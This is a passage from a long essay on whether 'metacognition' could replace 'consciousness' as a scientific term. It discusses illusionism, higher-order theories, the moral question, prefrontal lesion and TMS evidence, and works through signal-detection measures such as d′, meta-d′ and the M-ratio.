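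The argument depends on our refusal to call the computer conscious. Someone who trusts the list of abilities more than that refusal could conclude that the computer is conscious, or that nobody has written a good enough program. Rey remained interested in metacognition, and in 2000 he and Nelson guest-edited a special journal issue on metacognition and consciousness.

In *Consciousness as a Scientific Concept* (2013), Elizabeth Irvine reaches a similar conclusion by examining how scientists work. Experimenters can decide whether someone was conscious of a stimulus by asking, or by testing whether the person can tell it from another stimulus, and the two methods often give different results. In most sciences, researchers would improve the measures until they converged. Irvine argues that measures of consciousness do not converge because the word covers several different phenomena and mechanisms,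 and that scientists would do better to name those directly. Metacognition could be one of several terms that replace "consciousness".

Keith Frankish calls his version **illusionism**. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), he argues that experiences only seem to have the special felt properties that philosophers ascribe to them, because introspection presents certain physical states of the brain as if they had those properties. On this view, the problem of how a brain produces felt redness becomes the problem of why we are so convinced that it does. Frankish does not deny that people see, feel pain or are conscious in the functional senses, though he is easily misread on this. *Towards a Science of Mind* lists "illusion" among the words to avoid because it has two inconsistent definitions and writers often do not say which they mean.

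Of these three philosophers, Frankish gives self-monitoring the largest role, but even he does not replace "consciousness" with "metacognition." He uses introspection, a form of metacognition, to explain why people believe in phenomenal consciousness, which he considers an illusion. Higher-order theories also connect experience to self-monitoring, but on these theories self-monitoring makes experience real.

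In *Are we Explaining Consciousness Yet?*, Dennett (2000) instead identifies consciousness with access, meaning the availability of a content across the brain. He saw theorists converging on a version of the global workspace, and thought they should not treat this availability as the cause of consciousness, as though something else then had to happen. He compares consciousness to fame, since nothing further has to happen to a widely known person to make them famous. If he is right, "access" is a better replacement for "consciousness" than "metacognition" is, because a content can be available across the brain without the brain monitoring its own reliability.

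### What a change of word would gain

The best argument for "metacognition" is that people can measure it. Hart could check a feeling of knowing against a memory test, and later experimenters could check confidence in a perceptual judgement against its accuracy. No comparable test exists for reports of experience. Chopra (2026) grants much of this in *AI Consciousness Requires Validated Models of Human Consciousness*. He lists seven meanings of "consciousness", including wakefulness, access, metacognition and pleasure or pain, and says that access and metacognition already have fairly well-understood functional breakdowns.

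Chopra draws the opposite conclusion from it. Because metacognition is comparatively well understood, he thinks researchers should give priority to experience, where they have the least guidance. He also thinks they can study experience through people's reports, which are noisy measurements, and reduce the noise by repeating tests across many people. He imagines a theory which predicts that stimulating a particular part of the brain at a particular frequency will make people report seeing red when shown green. If such a surprising prediction proved right, the theory would deserve a good deal of belief.

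That is a fair answer to anyone who says a science of experience is impossible. A defender of "metacognition" can still point out that the data in Chopra's experiment would be people's statements about how things look to them, and that making such statements is self-monitoring in at least some cases. One of the main problems with this research is whether such reports are evidence about experience or only about people's judgements, and new terminology does not help with it.

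It is less clear that the change would produce agreement on terms. Theorists classify even blindsight, the case they know best, in incompatible ways. Block thinks the patients lack access, because they only guess when prompted. Chopra says they have a form of access, because the information guides their behaviour. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider say they lack self-monitoring, because they cannot assess their own success. *Consciousness as Uncommon Self-Knowledge* (2026) offers blindsight as a case where metacognitive reports partly survive the loss of consciousness. A patient who correctly says "I don't see anything there" might count as an accurate self-monitor, while one who wrongly says "I'm only guessing" might not. These writers are partly using "metacognition" for different things.

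Replacing "consciousness" with "metacognition" would help most when people are using "conscious" in different senses. Suppose one person says that a chatbot is conscious because it catches its own mistakes, and another says it isn't because it feels nothing. If the first person says "metacognitive" instead, they may find that they don't disagree. Adding a clause to say which sense is meant would work as well. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, on whether people can overlook events in their own minds, uses "conscious" in the access sense, explains how its hypothesis would read if the word meant experience, and distinguishes both senses from metacognitive awareness. Changing the word would not settle deeper disputes. Block and Dehaene both distinguish access from self-monitoring, but they disagree about whether experience is anything beyond access.

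### Does it change the subject?

In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers described a common pattern in work on consciousness. A researcher opens a paper with the mystery of why there is anything it is like to have a mind, presents a theory of something easier to explain, such as how people report their mental states, and then declares the mystery solved. Readers feel cheated because their question is still unanswered. Researchers invite this complaint when they call a theory of metacognition a theory of consciousness. They can avoid it by using only the word "metacognition", but then they are no longer discussing experience.

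An illusionist can answer that there is nothing further to study. That reply depends on illusionism, which most philosophers reject. A more interesting reply is that experience and metacognition are too closely connected for anyone to study experience while ignoring metacognition. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) argues for this by criticising **integrated information theory**, which identifies consciousness with the information a system holds as a whole over and above its parts.

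That definition does not require a system to know anything about itself, so the theory can ascribe consciousness to photodiodes and grids of logic gates. It also allows a system's experience to differ completely from what the system believes about it. Chalmers illustrated this problem by imagining surgeons who replace a person's neurons, one by one, with chips that do the same job. If experience depended on the neurons and not on the job, the colours the person sees might fade to nothing while he sincerely insisted that they were as bright as ever. In another version, a switch moves him between neurons and chips, and his experience changes from red to blue and back without his noticing. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* traces these results to the neglect of metacognition, and concludes that any scientific theory of consciousness must explain how we have metacognitive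 access to it.

This is a good argument against one theory, and it gives theorists of experience a reason to explain how people come to know about their experiences. It does not show that experience *is* metacognition. It is also about people, who can usually tell when a colour changes, so Block's dog is still a difficult case.

*Consciousness as Uncommon Self-Knowledge* rejects the replacement outright, based on a distinction from information theory. If somebody tosses a coin and tells two friends the result, either friend can report it, so the information is *redundant*. If somebody tosses two coins and shows one to each friend, neither friend alone can say whether the coins match, but together they can, so that information is *synergistic*. On this account, metacognition is redundant self-knowledge, which several parts of the brain hold and which can be put into words. Consciousness is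 synergistic self-knowledge, which no part holds alone and which is lost when the parts separate.

The evidence offered is that the anaesthetic propofol reduces synergy in the brain more than redundancy, and that patients lose consciousness before they lose all metacognitive function. Surgery that cuts the main connection between the two halves of the brain is also said to break up consciousness but leave each half able to monitor itself. These findings fit the proposal, but they do not test its central step, which is to define metacognition as the redundant part. A defender of self-monitoring could accept the propofol findings and still reject that definition. The proposal is more useful for showing that experience and self-monitoring can be given separate, measurable definitions, contrary to the case for replacement.

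### Is "metacognition" any clearer?

Miller's complaint about "consciousness" also applies, in a milder form, to "metacognition". *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that researchers still disagree about what separates a metacognitive process from a cognitive one, and about whether metacognition requires awareness. *Metacognition in psychology* recommends that researchers state their approach and assumptions more explicitly whenever they use the term.

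The most important question here is whether animals with metacognition are aware of their own knowledge. Comstock (2019), in *What do we need to know to know that animals are conscious*, dismisses this question because he takes metacognition to be conscious by definition. If he is right, "metacognition" cannot replace "consciousness", because one has to understand consciousness to understand metacognition. A definition like Nelson's does separate the two terms, but it also counts unnoticed adjustments, such as the typists' slowing, as metacognition. Hardly anybody has those in mind when they ask whether a creature is conscious.

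Comstock would solve the problem by defining *conscious* metacognition, devising a test for it in humans and then applying the test to animals. The plan is sensible, but it still uses the word "conscious", which "metacognition" was supposed to make unnecessary.

The ambiguity of "metacognition" is easy to fix. Researchers can specify explicit judgements or procedural regulation, and others will then know what to look for. Block, by contrast, admits that he cannot define experience without circularity. So "metacognition" is a better scientific term than an unqualified "consciousness", provided that writers say which kind they mean. It has this advantage because it leaves out experience, the sense of "consciousness" that is hardest to define.

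### What happens to the moral question?

When people ask whether an animal, a patient or a machine is conscious, they often want to know how they should treat it. Many philosophers base their answer on whether it has experiences. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. The LessWrong writer who defended both words took a similar view, that consciousness is a prerequisite for pain and so animals and babies automatically deserve moral consideration. One reason Chopra gives for studying experience first is that a system that has experiences may also have pleasant and unpleasant ones, and then it can suffer.

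If moral concern should depend on the capacity to suffer, replacing "consciousness" with "metacognition" would do harm. People would ask whether a newborn can monitor its own mind when they should ask whether it is in pain. A laptop that scans itself would also come closer to meeting the new standard than a dog in pain.

The best reply to the objection comes from several philosophers who deny that experience carries this much moral weight. In 2009, after brain scans suggested that some patients diagnosed as vegetative were conscious, Neil Levy and Julian Savulescu argued that experience makes someone's welfare count. But they held that the full moral status of a person, including a strong claim to go on living, requires a sophisticated kind of access. Levy went further in *The Value of Consciousness* (2014), arguing that experience explains much less of the value of our lives than people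 suppose.

François Kammerer approaches the issue from illusionism. If there are no felt properties, and suffering is bad because of how it feels, then it seems that nothing is wrong with suffering. An illusionist must either accept this or find another reason why pain matters. Kammerer calls this problem the normative challenge. He takes the second option in *Ethics Without Sentience* (2022), where he argues that if the mind is physical, experience probably has no special moral significance.

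Carruthers changed his mind about whether pain that is not conscious matters morally. In *Brute Experience* (1989) he argued that a pain is conscious only if the creature can think about it, that most animals cannot, and that their pains are therefore of no direct moral concern. Ten years later, in *Sympathy and Subjectivity*, he still doubted that animals have conscious experiences but held that we can properly sympathise with them, because an animal in pain wants the pain to stop, and the frustration of that desire is bad for it whether or not it has conscious experiences.

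These replies weaken the assumption that losing the word for experience means losing the moral question. They give little support to replacing "consciousness" with "metacognition", because none of these philosophers now substitutes self-monitoring for experience. Levy and Savulescu appeal to access, and Carruthers appeals to desires. In 1989 Carruthers defended the view closest to a moral version of the replacement, that a pain counts morally only if its owner can think about it, but he later abandoned it.

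## Is experience itself a kind of self-monitoring?

The case against replacing "consciousness" with "metacognition" depends largely on the claim that metacognition leaves out experience. Higher-order theorists reject that claim because they think a mental state is an experience in virtue of the person being, in some way, aware of having it. If they are right, studying the right kind of self-monitoring is studying experience, and nothing is lost by changing the word. But this kind of self-monitoring is rather different from the doubts and confidence ratings that psychologists usually study.

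### Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts

Higher-order theories start from cases, such as blindsight, in which people perceive something without consciously seeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes another case, a patient called D.F., who could not tell whether a letter-box was upright or horizontal after damage to her brain. Yet when she had to post a letter through a slot of the same shape, she turned the letter to the correct angle almost as well as anyone else. Her brain evidently registered the angle, and higher-order theories try to explain what was missing.

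One natural answer is that she was not aware of seeing it. We do not call a state conscious if the person in it is wholly unaware of being in it, an observation that philosophers call the *transitivity principle*. Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, treats the principle as common sense and not as a theory. His theory concerns what the awareness consists of. He says it is a thought, and Raymont (2005), in *From HOTs to Self-Representing States*, quotes his exact requirements, that the thought be "noninferential, nondispositional" and "assertoric". When the driver notices her fuel light, this happens:

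1. Her visual system goes into a state that represents an amber light at the edge of the dial. This is already perception, and it could affect what she does, but it is not yet conscious.
2. A thought accompanies that state, roughly "I am seeing an amber light". She must actually have the thought, and not just be ready to have it. It must assert that she is seeing the light, and not merely raise the possibility. It must also not seem to her to be a conclusion that she worked out.
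3. Because of this thought she is aware of seeing the light, so her seeing is conscious.
4. The thought itself normally stays unconscious. It becomes conscious only if she has a further thought about it, and then she is reflecting on her experience.

Step 4 prevents an infinite regress. If the thought had to be conscious, it would need another conscious thought about it, and so on. Step 2 allows unconscious inference. On Rosenthal's view, a man who unconsciously registers the spring in his step, and so comes to think that he is cheerful, is consciously cheerful.

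Dienes and Perner, in *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction*, apply the theory to a word flashed too briefly to see. People who have just been shown "butter" this way are more likely than usual to say "butter" when asked to name a milk product, and they can often pick out the word if told to guess. On Dienes and Perner's account, the word's meaning is active in people's minds, but they lack the thought "I see that the word is butter".

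Dienes and Perner call thoughts about one's own mental states metacognition, and say that unconscious metacognition provides all our conscious experiences at every waking moment. Rosenthal disagrees, using "metacognition" only for monitoring and assessing what one knows, and says that the awareness in his theory is "plainly different". A person can be aware of a state without being able to assess it, and can monitor states without being aware of them. For example, when an answer pops into someone's head, something must have checked the unconscious steps for relevance.

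This disagreement is mostly about the word "metacognition". If it covers any representation of one's own mental processes, Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts qualify. But then the replacement works only for a kind of self-monitoring that people seldom notice and that involves no judgement about whether they are right. A reader who took "metacognition" to mean something like a student judging how well she knows her notes would be misled.

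### What else could the higher-order state be?

Philosophers have proposed alternatives to Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts. David Armstrong thought that we perceive our own mental states through something like an inner sense. Peter Carruthers proposed in 1996 that a conscious state need only be available to cause a thought about itself. Rosenthal doubts that this availability could make anyone aware of anything, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers later gave up higher-order theories altogether. Uriah Kriegel holds that our awareness of a conscious state is part of that state.

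Three more recent accounts come from psychology and neuroscience. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau calls his **perceptual reality monitoring**. Activity in the visual parts of the brain can come from the world, from the person's own imagination or from random noise, and the brain needs some way of telling which. Lau proposes that a mechanism sorts these signals, and that the person has a conscious perception when it classes a signal as a reliable sign of what is out there now. The higher-order state is then something like a tag on a sensory signal, and it doesn't have to repeat what the signal represents. Lau describes the process as *subpersonal*, meaning that part of the brain carries it out, not the person.

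Such a tag differs from a confidence judgement. In a familiar illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who has measured the lines can be certain they are equal, but they still look unequal.

Stephen Fleming starts from the idea that the brain infers the causes of its sensory input. In a 2019 paper on awareness reports as inference, he proposes that it also infers something simpler about itself, whether it is seeing anything at all. This estimate is the higher-order state. "Seeing something" covers many possible contents, such as a face or a red patch, while "seeing nothing" covers none. The estimate differs from confidence, because people can be quite sure that nothing was there. Fleming also thinks that moving from "nothing" to "something" requires the brain to revise more of its model, which would account for Dehaene's ignition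 without assuming that broadcasting makes a content conscious. His proposal is primarily about why people *report* awareness, and claiming that it explains experience takes a further step.

Axel Cleeremans thinks the brain has to learn to be conscious. In *Learning to be conscious*, he, Achoui and colleagues describe one network that learns about the world and a second that takes the first network's internal activity as input and learns about that. If activity in neuron A regularly drives neuron B, the connection between them contains this fact, but no other part of the brain can use it until a third neuron represents the link. The team calls this step *redescription*. The resulting higher-order states are unconscious and need no concepts, and the brain could form them almost anywhere.

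Learning changes experience. Wine tastes different to an expert, and fluent readers who count the letter F in a passage often miss the ones in "of" because they no longer notice such words. Cleeremans and colleagues go further and claim that without this learning there would be no experience at all. They admit that there is little evidence so far that the brain learns about itself. They also think that experience requires caring about some of one's states more than others, which goes beyond what "metacognition" ordinarily means.

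### A thought about nothing

On Rosenthal's theory, a conscious experience involves a mental state and a thought about that state, and one might occur without the other. Suppose someone has the thought "I am seeing red" while her visual system is not in the corresponding state. If she then experiences red, the visual state seems to contribute nothing, since the thought produced the experience on its own. If she does not, the thought is not enough to make it seem to her that she sees red.

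Rosenthal accepts that a person can have an experience even when the mental state she thinks she is in does not exist. His example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is dental patients who say that drilling hurts although the nerve in the tooth is dead. Fear and the vibration of the drill lead them to think they are in pain. When the dentist explains this, they feel only the vibration. Critics reply that fear may have caused an ordinary state of pain, much as a placebo can relieve one. The philosopher Rocco Gennaro, who also defends a higher-order theory, thinks there is no experience unless the person is actually in the state.

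Block pressed the objection in his 2011 paper *The higher order approach to consciousness is defunct*. He argued that pain matters to us because it is awful, and that it would be mysterious if a mere thought about being in pain were also awful.

Rosenthal answers that nothing in higher-order theories implies that such empty thoughts ever occur, so a theorist could stipulate that they don't. He also argues that our awareness of our own states is sometimes wrong. In experiments on change blindness, people fail to notice a large change in a picture and remain aware of seeing the old version, though evidence suggests that their visual systems have registered the new one. He regards a thought about a state that does not exist as an extreme case of the same error.

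Change blindness is good evidence that people can misdescribe what they see, but weaker evidence about empty thoughts, which are about a mental state that doesn't exist, because in those experiments there is a visual state to misdescribe. Stipulating that the first state must exist avoids the problem of empty thoughts without explaining what that state contributes. Its contribution also affects whether "metacognition" can replace "experience". If the thought alone is enough, experience is entirely self-monitoring. If both the thought and the first state are necessary, "metacognition" describes only the thought, and researchers studying pain must also study whatever the thought is about.

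### Creatures without the concepts

A thought such as "I am in pain" seems to require the concept of pain, which dogs and newborn babies may lack. Block used the example of a dog with a sore paw to argue that experience does not depend on such thoughts. Higher-order theorists can deny that the dog has experiences, which few people will believe, or they can propose that experience requires only a simpler kind of thought.

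Gennaro has tried the second approach. He suggested that animals might have a simple concept of *seeing green* without the harder concept of an *experience of green*. The Stanford article objects that the simple concept may only be about which way someone's eyes point, which isn't a mental state, and that a concept of a mental state is again too demanding for most animals. Robert Van Gulick suggests that the monitoring could be implicit in how an animal uses its perceptions. But implicit monitoring is hard to limit, because an animal's drinking would then implicitly represent its thirst, and every mental state of every creature would count as conscious.

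Lau's tag and Cleeremans's redescriptions need no concepts, so they avoid the problem in this form. They also avoid a related one. From a high window you can consciously see hundreds of trees, cars and roofs at once, and on Rosenthal's theory this would require either a great many thoughts or a few very complicated ones. A simple tag does not need to copy the scene. Still, Cleeremans and colleagues say that experience depends on having enough computing power to model oneself, on continuous learning, and on growing up among others whose minds one has to predict. If so, it is unclear what a newborn or an animal that lives alone feels, and they leave open which creatures qualify.

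### Correlation and identity

Even if researchers found a higher-order state accompanying every experience in every species they tested, Block would say, as he did about access, that the two can occur together without being the same. The experience might cause the higher-order state, or something else might cause both.

Higher-order theorists can reply that scientists accept identities without ruling out every alternative by logic. Chemists identify water with H₂O because doing so fully explains how water behaves. To identify experience with higher-order states, we would likewise need good reason to think that those states are enough on their own to produce experience.

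Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, go further and blame Block's starting point, which is that nobody can define experience in terms of causes and functions. They call this concept of experience "inscrutable" and say that anyone who adopts it has ruled out an explanation before looking for one. They prefer to start from the idea that conscious states are the ones we are aware of being in.

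They have a point, but their starting assumption also favours one side. If we define conscious states as those we are aware of, some form of self-monitoring is bound to be part of the explanation. Someone who starts from the example of a dog in pain would not accept that definition. Since definitions cannot settle the matter, the more useful approach is to disrupt monitoring and test whether experience is disrupted too.

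### Telling imagination from perception

Lau's account predicts that the brain has a mechanism for distinguishing real from imagined sights, and that this mechanism can make mistakes. In 1910 the psychologist Cheves Perky asked people to picture objects such as a banana on a screen while she secretly projected faint images of them. Her participants mistook the projections for images they had imagined.

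Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming updated the experiment in 2023. They tested each person on a single critical trial, because people who know that real patterns sometimes appear start looking for them. Participants imagined a pattern of stripes while, in some cases, a real pattern gradually appeared in visual noise. The results fitted a model in which the brain adds the imagined and real signals, and people judge the pattern real when the total is strong enough, so they should be unable to tell a vivid enough mental image from something real.

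In a 2025 brain-imaging study by Dijkstra, Fleming and two co-workers, 26 people looked for a faint pattern while imagining either the same pattern or a different one. The faint pattern was present half the time. When people vividly imagined the same pattern, they were more likely to say that it was there, including when it was not. The fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain, was more active when people judged the pattern to be real, as was the anterior insula, which is further forward.

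This is good evidence for something like reality monitoring, but much weaker evidence that reality monitoring produces experience, because vivid imagining is an experience too. The people who thought they were only imagining the stripes still had a mental image. Lau can reply that the mechanism also separates both perceiving and imagining from noise, and that the signals it classes as noise are the unconscious ones. But these experiments tested the boundary between real and imagined, not between experienced and unexperienced.

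### Has impaired monitoring ever removed experience?

Most of the causal evidence concerns the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, where many higher-order theorists expect to find the monitoring. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, compared seven patients with damage to the foremost part of this region to 11 patients with temporal lobe damage and 19 healthy people.

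In one task, participants saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds, chose the one with more dots, and rated their confidence. The program adjusted the difficulty so that each participant was right about 65% of the time. In the other task, they studied 50 words, chose which of two words had been on the list, and again rated their confidence. The researchers then calculated the M-ratio, which is 1 when a person's confidence ratings reflect all the information behind their answers.

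| Group | M-ratio, dots | M-ratio, words |
|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal damage (7) | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe damage (11) | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Healthy (19) | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The prefrontal patients were as accurate as the others and, on average, as confident, but their confidence about the dots did not track whether they were right. They monitored themselves normally on the memory task, so the damage had not affected self-monitoring in general. The group was small, and the damage spread beyond the area of interest. Judging one's own perception might also simply be harder than judging one's memory. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, found that macaques' monitoring of their own memory also depended on the prefrontal cortex, specifically on an upper region and not on the part above the eyes.

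Nothing in the dots experiment suggests that the patients stopped seeing dots. Fleming and colleagues did not set out to measure visibility, but they cite an earlier study in which patients with prefrontal damage gave lower visibility ratings to briefly shown, masked stimuli. In *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, Fleming and Dolan (2012) describe one explanation, that the brain gathers evidence for the answer and evidence for the report of seeing along separate routes, and the damage affects only the second. The lower ratings are the result closest to what a higher-order theorist would want, but they show only that patients reported seeing less, not that they saw nothing.

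Experimenters can also briefly disturb the prefrontal cortex of healthy people with magnetic pulses through the skull. Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues did this in 2010 with 20 participants, who said whether a square was on the left and a diamond on the right or the reverse. The shapes appeared for 33 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and participants also rated each view as clear or unclear. After 20 seconds of pulses to each side of the prefrontal cortex, they were as accurate as before. But when they identified the shapes correctly, they rated them as clear less often, and their ratings followed their accuracy less closely. Sham stimulation did not have this effect.

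Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017, *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*) tried twice to replicate the result. They replaced the sham stimulation with real pulses to the crown of the head, and instead of rating clarity, participants chose between "random guess" and "at least some confidence". In the first experiment, they analysed 53 of the 90 people tested. Prefrontal stimulation had no detectable effect on metacognition. In the second, they analysed 17 of 27 people. After prefrontal stimulation, three got clearly worse at monitoring themselves, four got clearly better and ten changed little. None of the 17 got worse after prefrontal stimulation while staying the same after crown stimulation.

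The dispute that followed was about which participants Bor's team had excluded. They left out anyone whose rates of correct or mistaken responses were close to 0% or 100%, because the statistics become unstable there. This rule would have excluded 13 of Rounis's 20 participants. When Bor's team put back the participants they had excluded, the difference between prefrontal and control stimulation became statistically significant, though mostly because the control group had improved. Ruby and colleagues (2018), in *On a failed attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, objected that the new design made a positive result less likely. Their computer simulations also indicated that the exclusions did not serve their purpose. Bor's team replied in *Response to Ruby et al* that they had never denied other evidence for a prefrontal role, and that safe levels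 of stimulation might be too weak to have an effect.

Later results have been mixed:

- *Perceptual metacognition of human faces* (2020) reports that the side of the prefrontal cortex does play a causal part in judging one's own perception of faces.
- Martin, Lane and Hsu (2022), in *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*, planned another repetition of the Rounis experiment. When they ran it, the original effect did not appear.
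- Hobot (2023) reports with co-workers that stimulating a different prefrontal area, near the midline, made people better at judging their own perception.

So researchers cannot yet reliably impair monitoring with this method, and when they have, people went on seeing the shapes.

These experiments measure how accurate monitoring is, but higher-order theories require only that it occurs. According to Fleming and Dolan, people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder common in long-term heavy drinkers, have less accurate feelings of knowing than other amnesic patients whose recognition memory is just as good. The Korsakoff's patients still have feelings of knowing, and similarly a patient with an M-ratio of 0.46 could have a higher-order thought on every trial.

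More extensive damage is a better test, since it might remove the higher-order states altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people remain conscious after lobotomies and other extensive prefrontal damage, while damage to small areas at the back of the brain can abolish the experience of motion. People absorbed in a film also show little prefrontal activity. But electrical stimulation of some prefrontal areas can cause hallucinations, and the tissue that survives prefrontal damage may be enough for monitoring to continue.

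In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published an adversarial collaboration in *Nature*, in which supporters of rival theories agreed on the experiments and predictions in advance. The study had 256 participants and compared global workspace theory with integrated information theory, but did not include a higher-order theory. The team found that the prefrontal cortex carried only limited information about some features of what people saw. This is a problem for anyone who locates Rosenthal's detailed thoughts there, but less of a problem for Lau, whose tag need not specify what the person is seeing.

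*Consciousness as Uncommon Self-Knowledge*, a 2026 preprint that assigns metacognition to redundant information and consciousness to synergistic information, makes a prediction that directly conflicts with higher-order theories. It counts higher-order representations as redundant, so disrupting synergy should impair experience while leaving confidence judgements partly intact. It also predicts that experience occurs when the brain combines information, about 50 to 100 milliseconds before broadcasting. The preprint reports no new experiment, and at least 19 measures of synergy exist, based on incompatible assumptions, so the result of a test could depend on which measure researchers chose.

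*Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness are Empirically False* (2020) argues that two studies of metacognition already show that people can be aware of a mental state without its becoming conscious, so awareness of a state cannot be what makes it conscious. Rosenthal can reply to this, because he holds that people can monitor states they are not aware of. Higher-order theorists can also answer the lobotomy evidence. Gennaro places the higher-order states mainly in parietal and cingulate areas, further back in the brain, and Cleeremans thinks they could be almost anywhere.

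Each answer is reasonable, but together they mean that most of the available tests can't count against the theories. If a higher-order state may be anywhere in the brain and need not affect a person's confidence, almost any result in this literature could be consistent with it. Researchers would also have little reason to replace "consciousness" with "metacognition", since the main advantage of "metacognition" was that they could measure it.

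## How is metacognition measured?

A good measure of metacognition has to separate self-monitoring from skill at the task. Someone who answers nearly every question correctly and always feels sure will seem to monitor their own thinking well, even if they are only good at the questions. The M-ratio, which was low for patients with prefrontal damage when they judged dots, is an attempt to separate the two abilities using **signal detection theory**, a mathematical account of how people decide when their evidence is unreliable.

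### Noisy evidence and d′

Suppose an experimenter flashes a faint line on a screen 200 times. The line tilts slightly left on 100 trials and right on the other 100, and an observer says which way it tilted each time. The brain's response to the same line varies from trial to trial. Signal detection theory represents the response on each trial as a single number, called the evidence. Positive numbers favor a right tilt, negative numbers favor a left tilt, and numbers further from zero are stronger evidence.

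Over many trials, the evidence forms two bell curves, one centred above zero for right-tilting lines and one centred below zero for left-tilting lines. The curves overlap, so a left-tilting line sometimes produces evidence for a right tilt. The observer answers "right" whenever the evidence is above a cut-off, called the *criterion*. An observer with no preference for either answer puts the criterion at zero, halfway between the curves.

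**d′** (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation. To calculate it, we need the hit rate H, which is the proportion of right-tilting lines that the observer calls "right", and the false-alarm rate F, which is the proportion of left-tilting lines that the observer also calls "right":

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.75) is 0.674 and z(0.25) is −0.674. An observer who gets 75% of each kind of line right has a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25, so d′ is 0.674 − (−0.674), or about 1.35.

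The percentage of correct answers is a worse measure than d′ because it also depends on the criterion. Another observer who sees the lines equally well but leans towards saying "right" might call 91 of the 100 right-tilting lines "right", along with 50 of the 100 left-tilting ones. She would be correct on only about 71% of trials, against 75% for the first observer, but her d′ would still be about 1.34.

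### Confidence in right and wrong answers

So far the task is first-order, because the observer judges only the line. To add a second-order task, the experimenter asks after each answer whether the observer's confidence in it is high or low. Three imaginary observers each answer 150 of the 200 trials correctly without favouring either answer, so each has a d′ of 1.35.

| Observer | Highly confident when right (of 150) | Highly confident when wrong (of 50) | Highly confident overall |
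|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (67%) | 18 (36%) | 59% |
| B | 75 (50%) | 25 (50%) | 50% |
| C | 125 (83%) | 30 (60%) | 78% |

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish three things that researchers might want to know about people like these:

- **Metacognitive bias** is how confident someone is overall, whether or not they are right. C is more confident than A, although both are equally accurate.
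- **Metacognitive sensitivity** is how well someone's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. B has none, because B is just as likely to be highly confident after a mistake as after a correct answer.
- **Metacognitive efficiency** is how good someone's sensitivity is, given how well they do the task.

A measure of metacognitive efficiency is necessary because task performance limits metacognitive sensitivity. Someone who sees nothing and guesses between two options will be right on about half the trials, but has no evidence to distinguish the correct guesses from the mistakes. It would be unfair to say that this person is bad at self-monitoring. Conversely, an easy task makes almost anybody's confidence look informative.

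### Deriving meta-d′ and the M-ratio

We can measure efficiency by comparing each observer with an ideal one, who uses the same evidence for the answer and for the confidence rating. Consider only the right-tilting lines, since the left-tilting ones are a mirror image. Their evidence has an average of d′/2, which is 0.674. The ideal observer answers "right" when the evidence is above zero, and is highly confident when it is more than some distance k from zero in either direction. If Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x, which reverses z, then:

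proportion of trials right and highly confident = Φ(d′/2 − k)

proportion of trials wrong and highly confident = Φ(−d′/2 − k)

A was right and highly confident on 100 of 200 trials, or half. Since Φ(0) is a half, k must be 0.674. The second formula then gives Φ(−1.35), or about 0.089, so an ideal observer with A's d′ would be highly confident on 17.7 of the wrong answers, compared with A's 18.

C was right and highly confident on 125 trials, a proportion of 0.625, which gives a k of 0.356. With that k, the predicted number of highly confident errors is 30.3, and C made 30. So A and C both monitor themselves about as well as their evidence allows, and differ only in that C needs less evidence before reporting high confidence.

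For B, who was right and highly confident on 75 trials, k would be 0.993. An ideal observer with that k would have been highly confident on only about ten of the wrong answers, but B was highly confident on 25.

**Meta-d′** turns this comparison into a number by working backwards. We ignore the observer's actual d′ and ask what d′ an ideal observer would need in order to produce the same confidence ratings. If we call the unknown value m, then for someone who favours neither answer:

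highly confident share of right answers = Φ(m/2 − k) / Φ(m/2)

highly confident share of wrong answers = Φ(−m/2 − k) / Φ(−m/2)

The denominators are the proportions of right and wrong answers that an observer with a d′ of m would give. We know both shares from the table, so we can solve for m and k. The solution for m is the meta-d′, and:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

For A, meta-d′ is about 1.33 and the M-ratio is 0.98. For C, they are 1.37 and 1.02. The ratios aren't exactly 1 because trial counts such as 17.7 had to be rounded to whole numbers. For B, the two shares are equal. That happens only when m is 0, because the evidence is then equally strong, on average, for right and wrong answers. B's meta-d′ and M-ratio are therefore 0, although B sees the lines as well as the others.

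In most experiments, observers rate their confidence on more than two levels and slightly favour one answer. Software then finds the meta-d′ that best fits all the ratings, usually keeping the criterion for the answer where the observer put it. The calculation still assumes that the evidence forms two bell curves of equal width.

### What does an M-ratio of 0.7 mean?

Fleming and Lau interpret an M-ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence behind the answer was lost by the time the person rated their confidence. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, illustrates this by simulating an observer with a d′ of 2 and adding random noise to the evidence for the confidence rating but not to the evidence for the answer. The observer's accuracy stayed the same, but the M-ratio fell to about 0.64.

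A low M-ratio can result from added noise or from a person repeatedly changing how much evidence they count as "highly confident", and researchers cannot tell the two apart using meta-d′. The ratio can also be above 1, for instance when people keep thinking about what they saw after answering, or have a hunch they did not use in their answer.

### Other measures and what they correct

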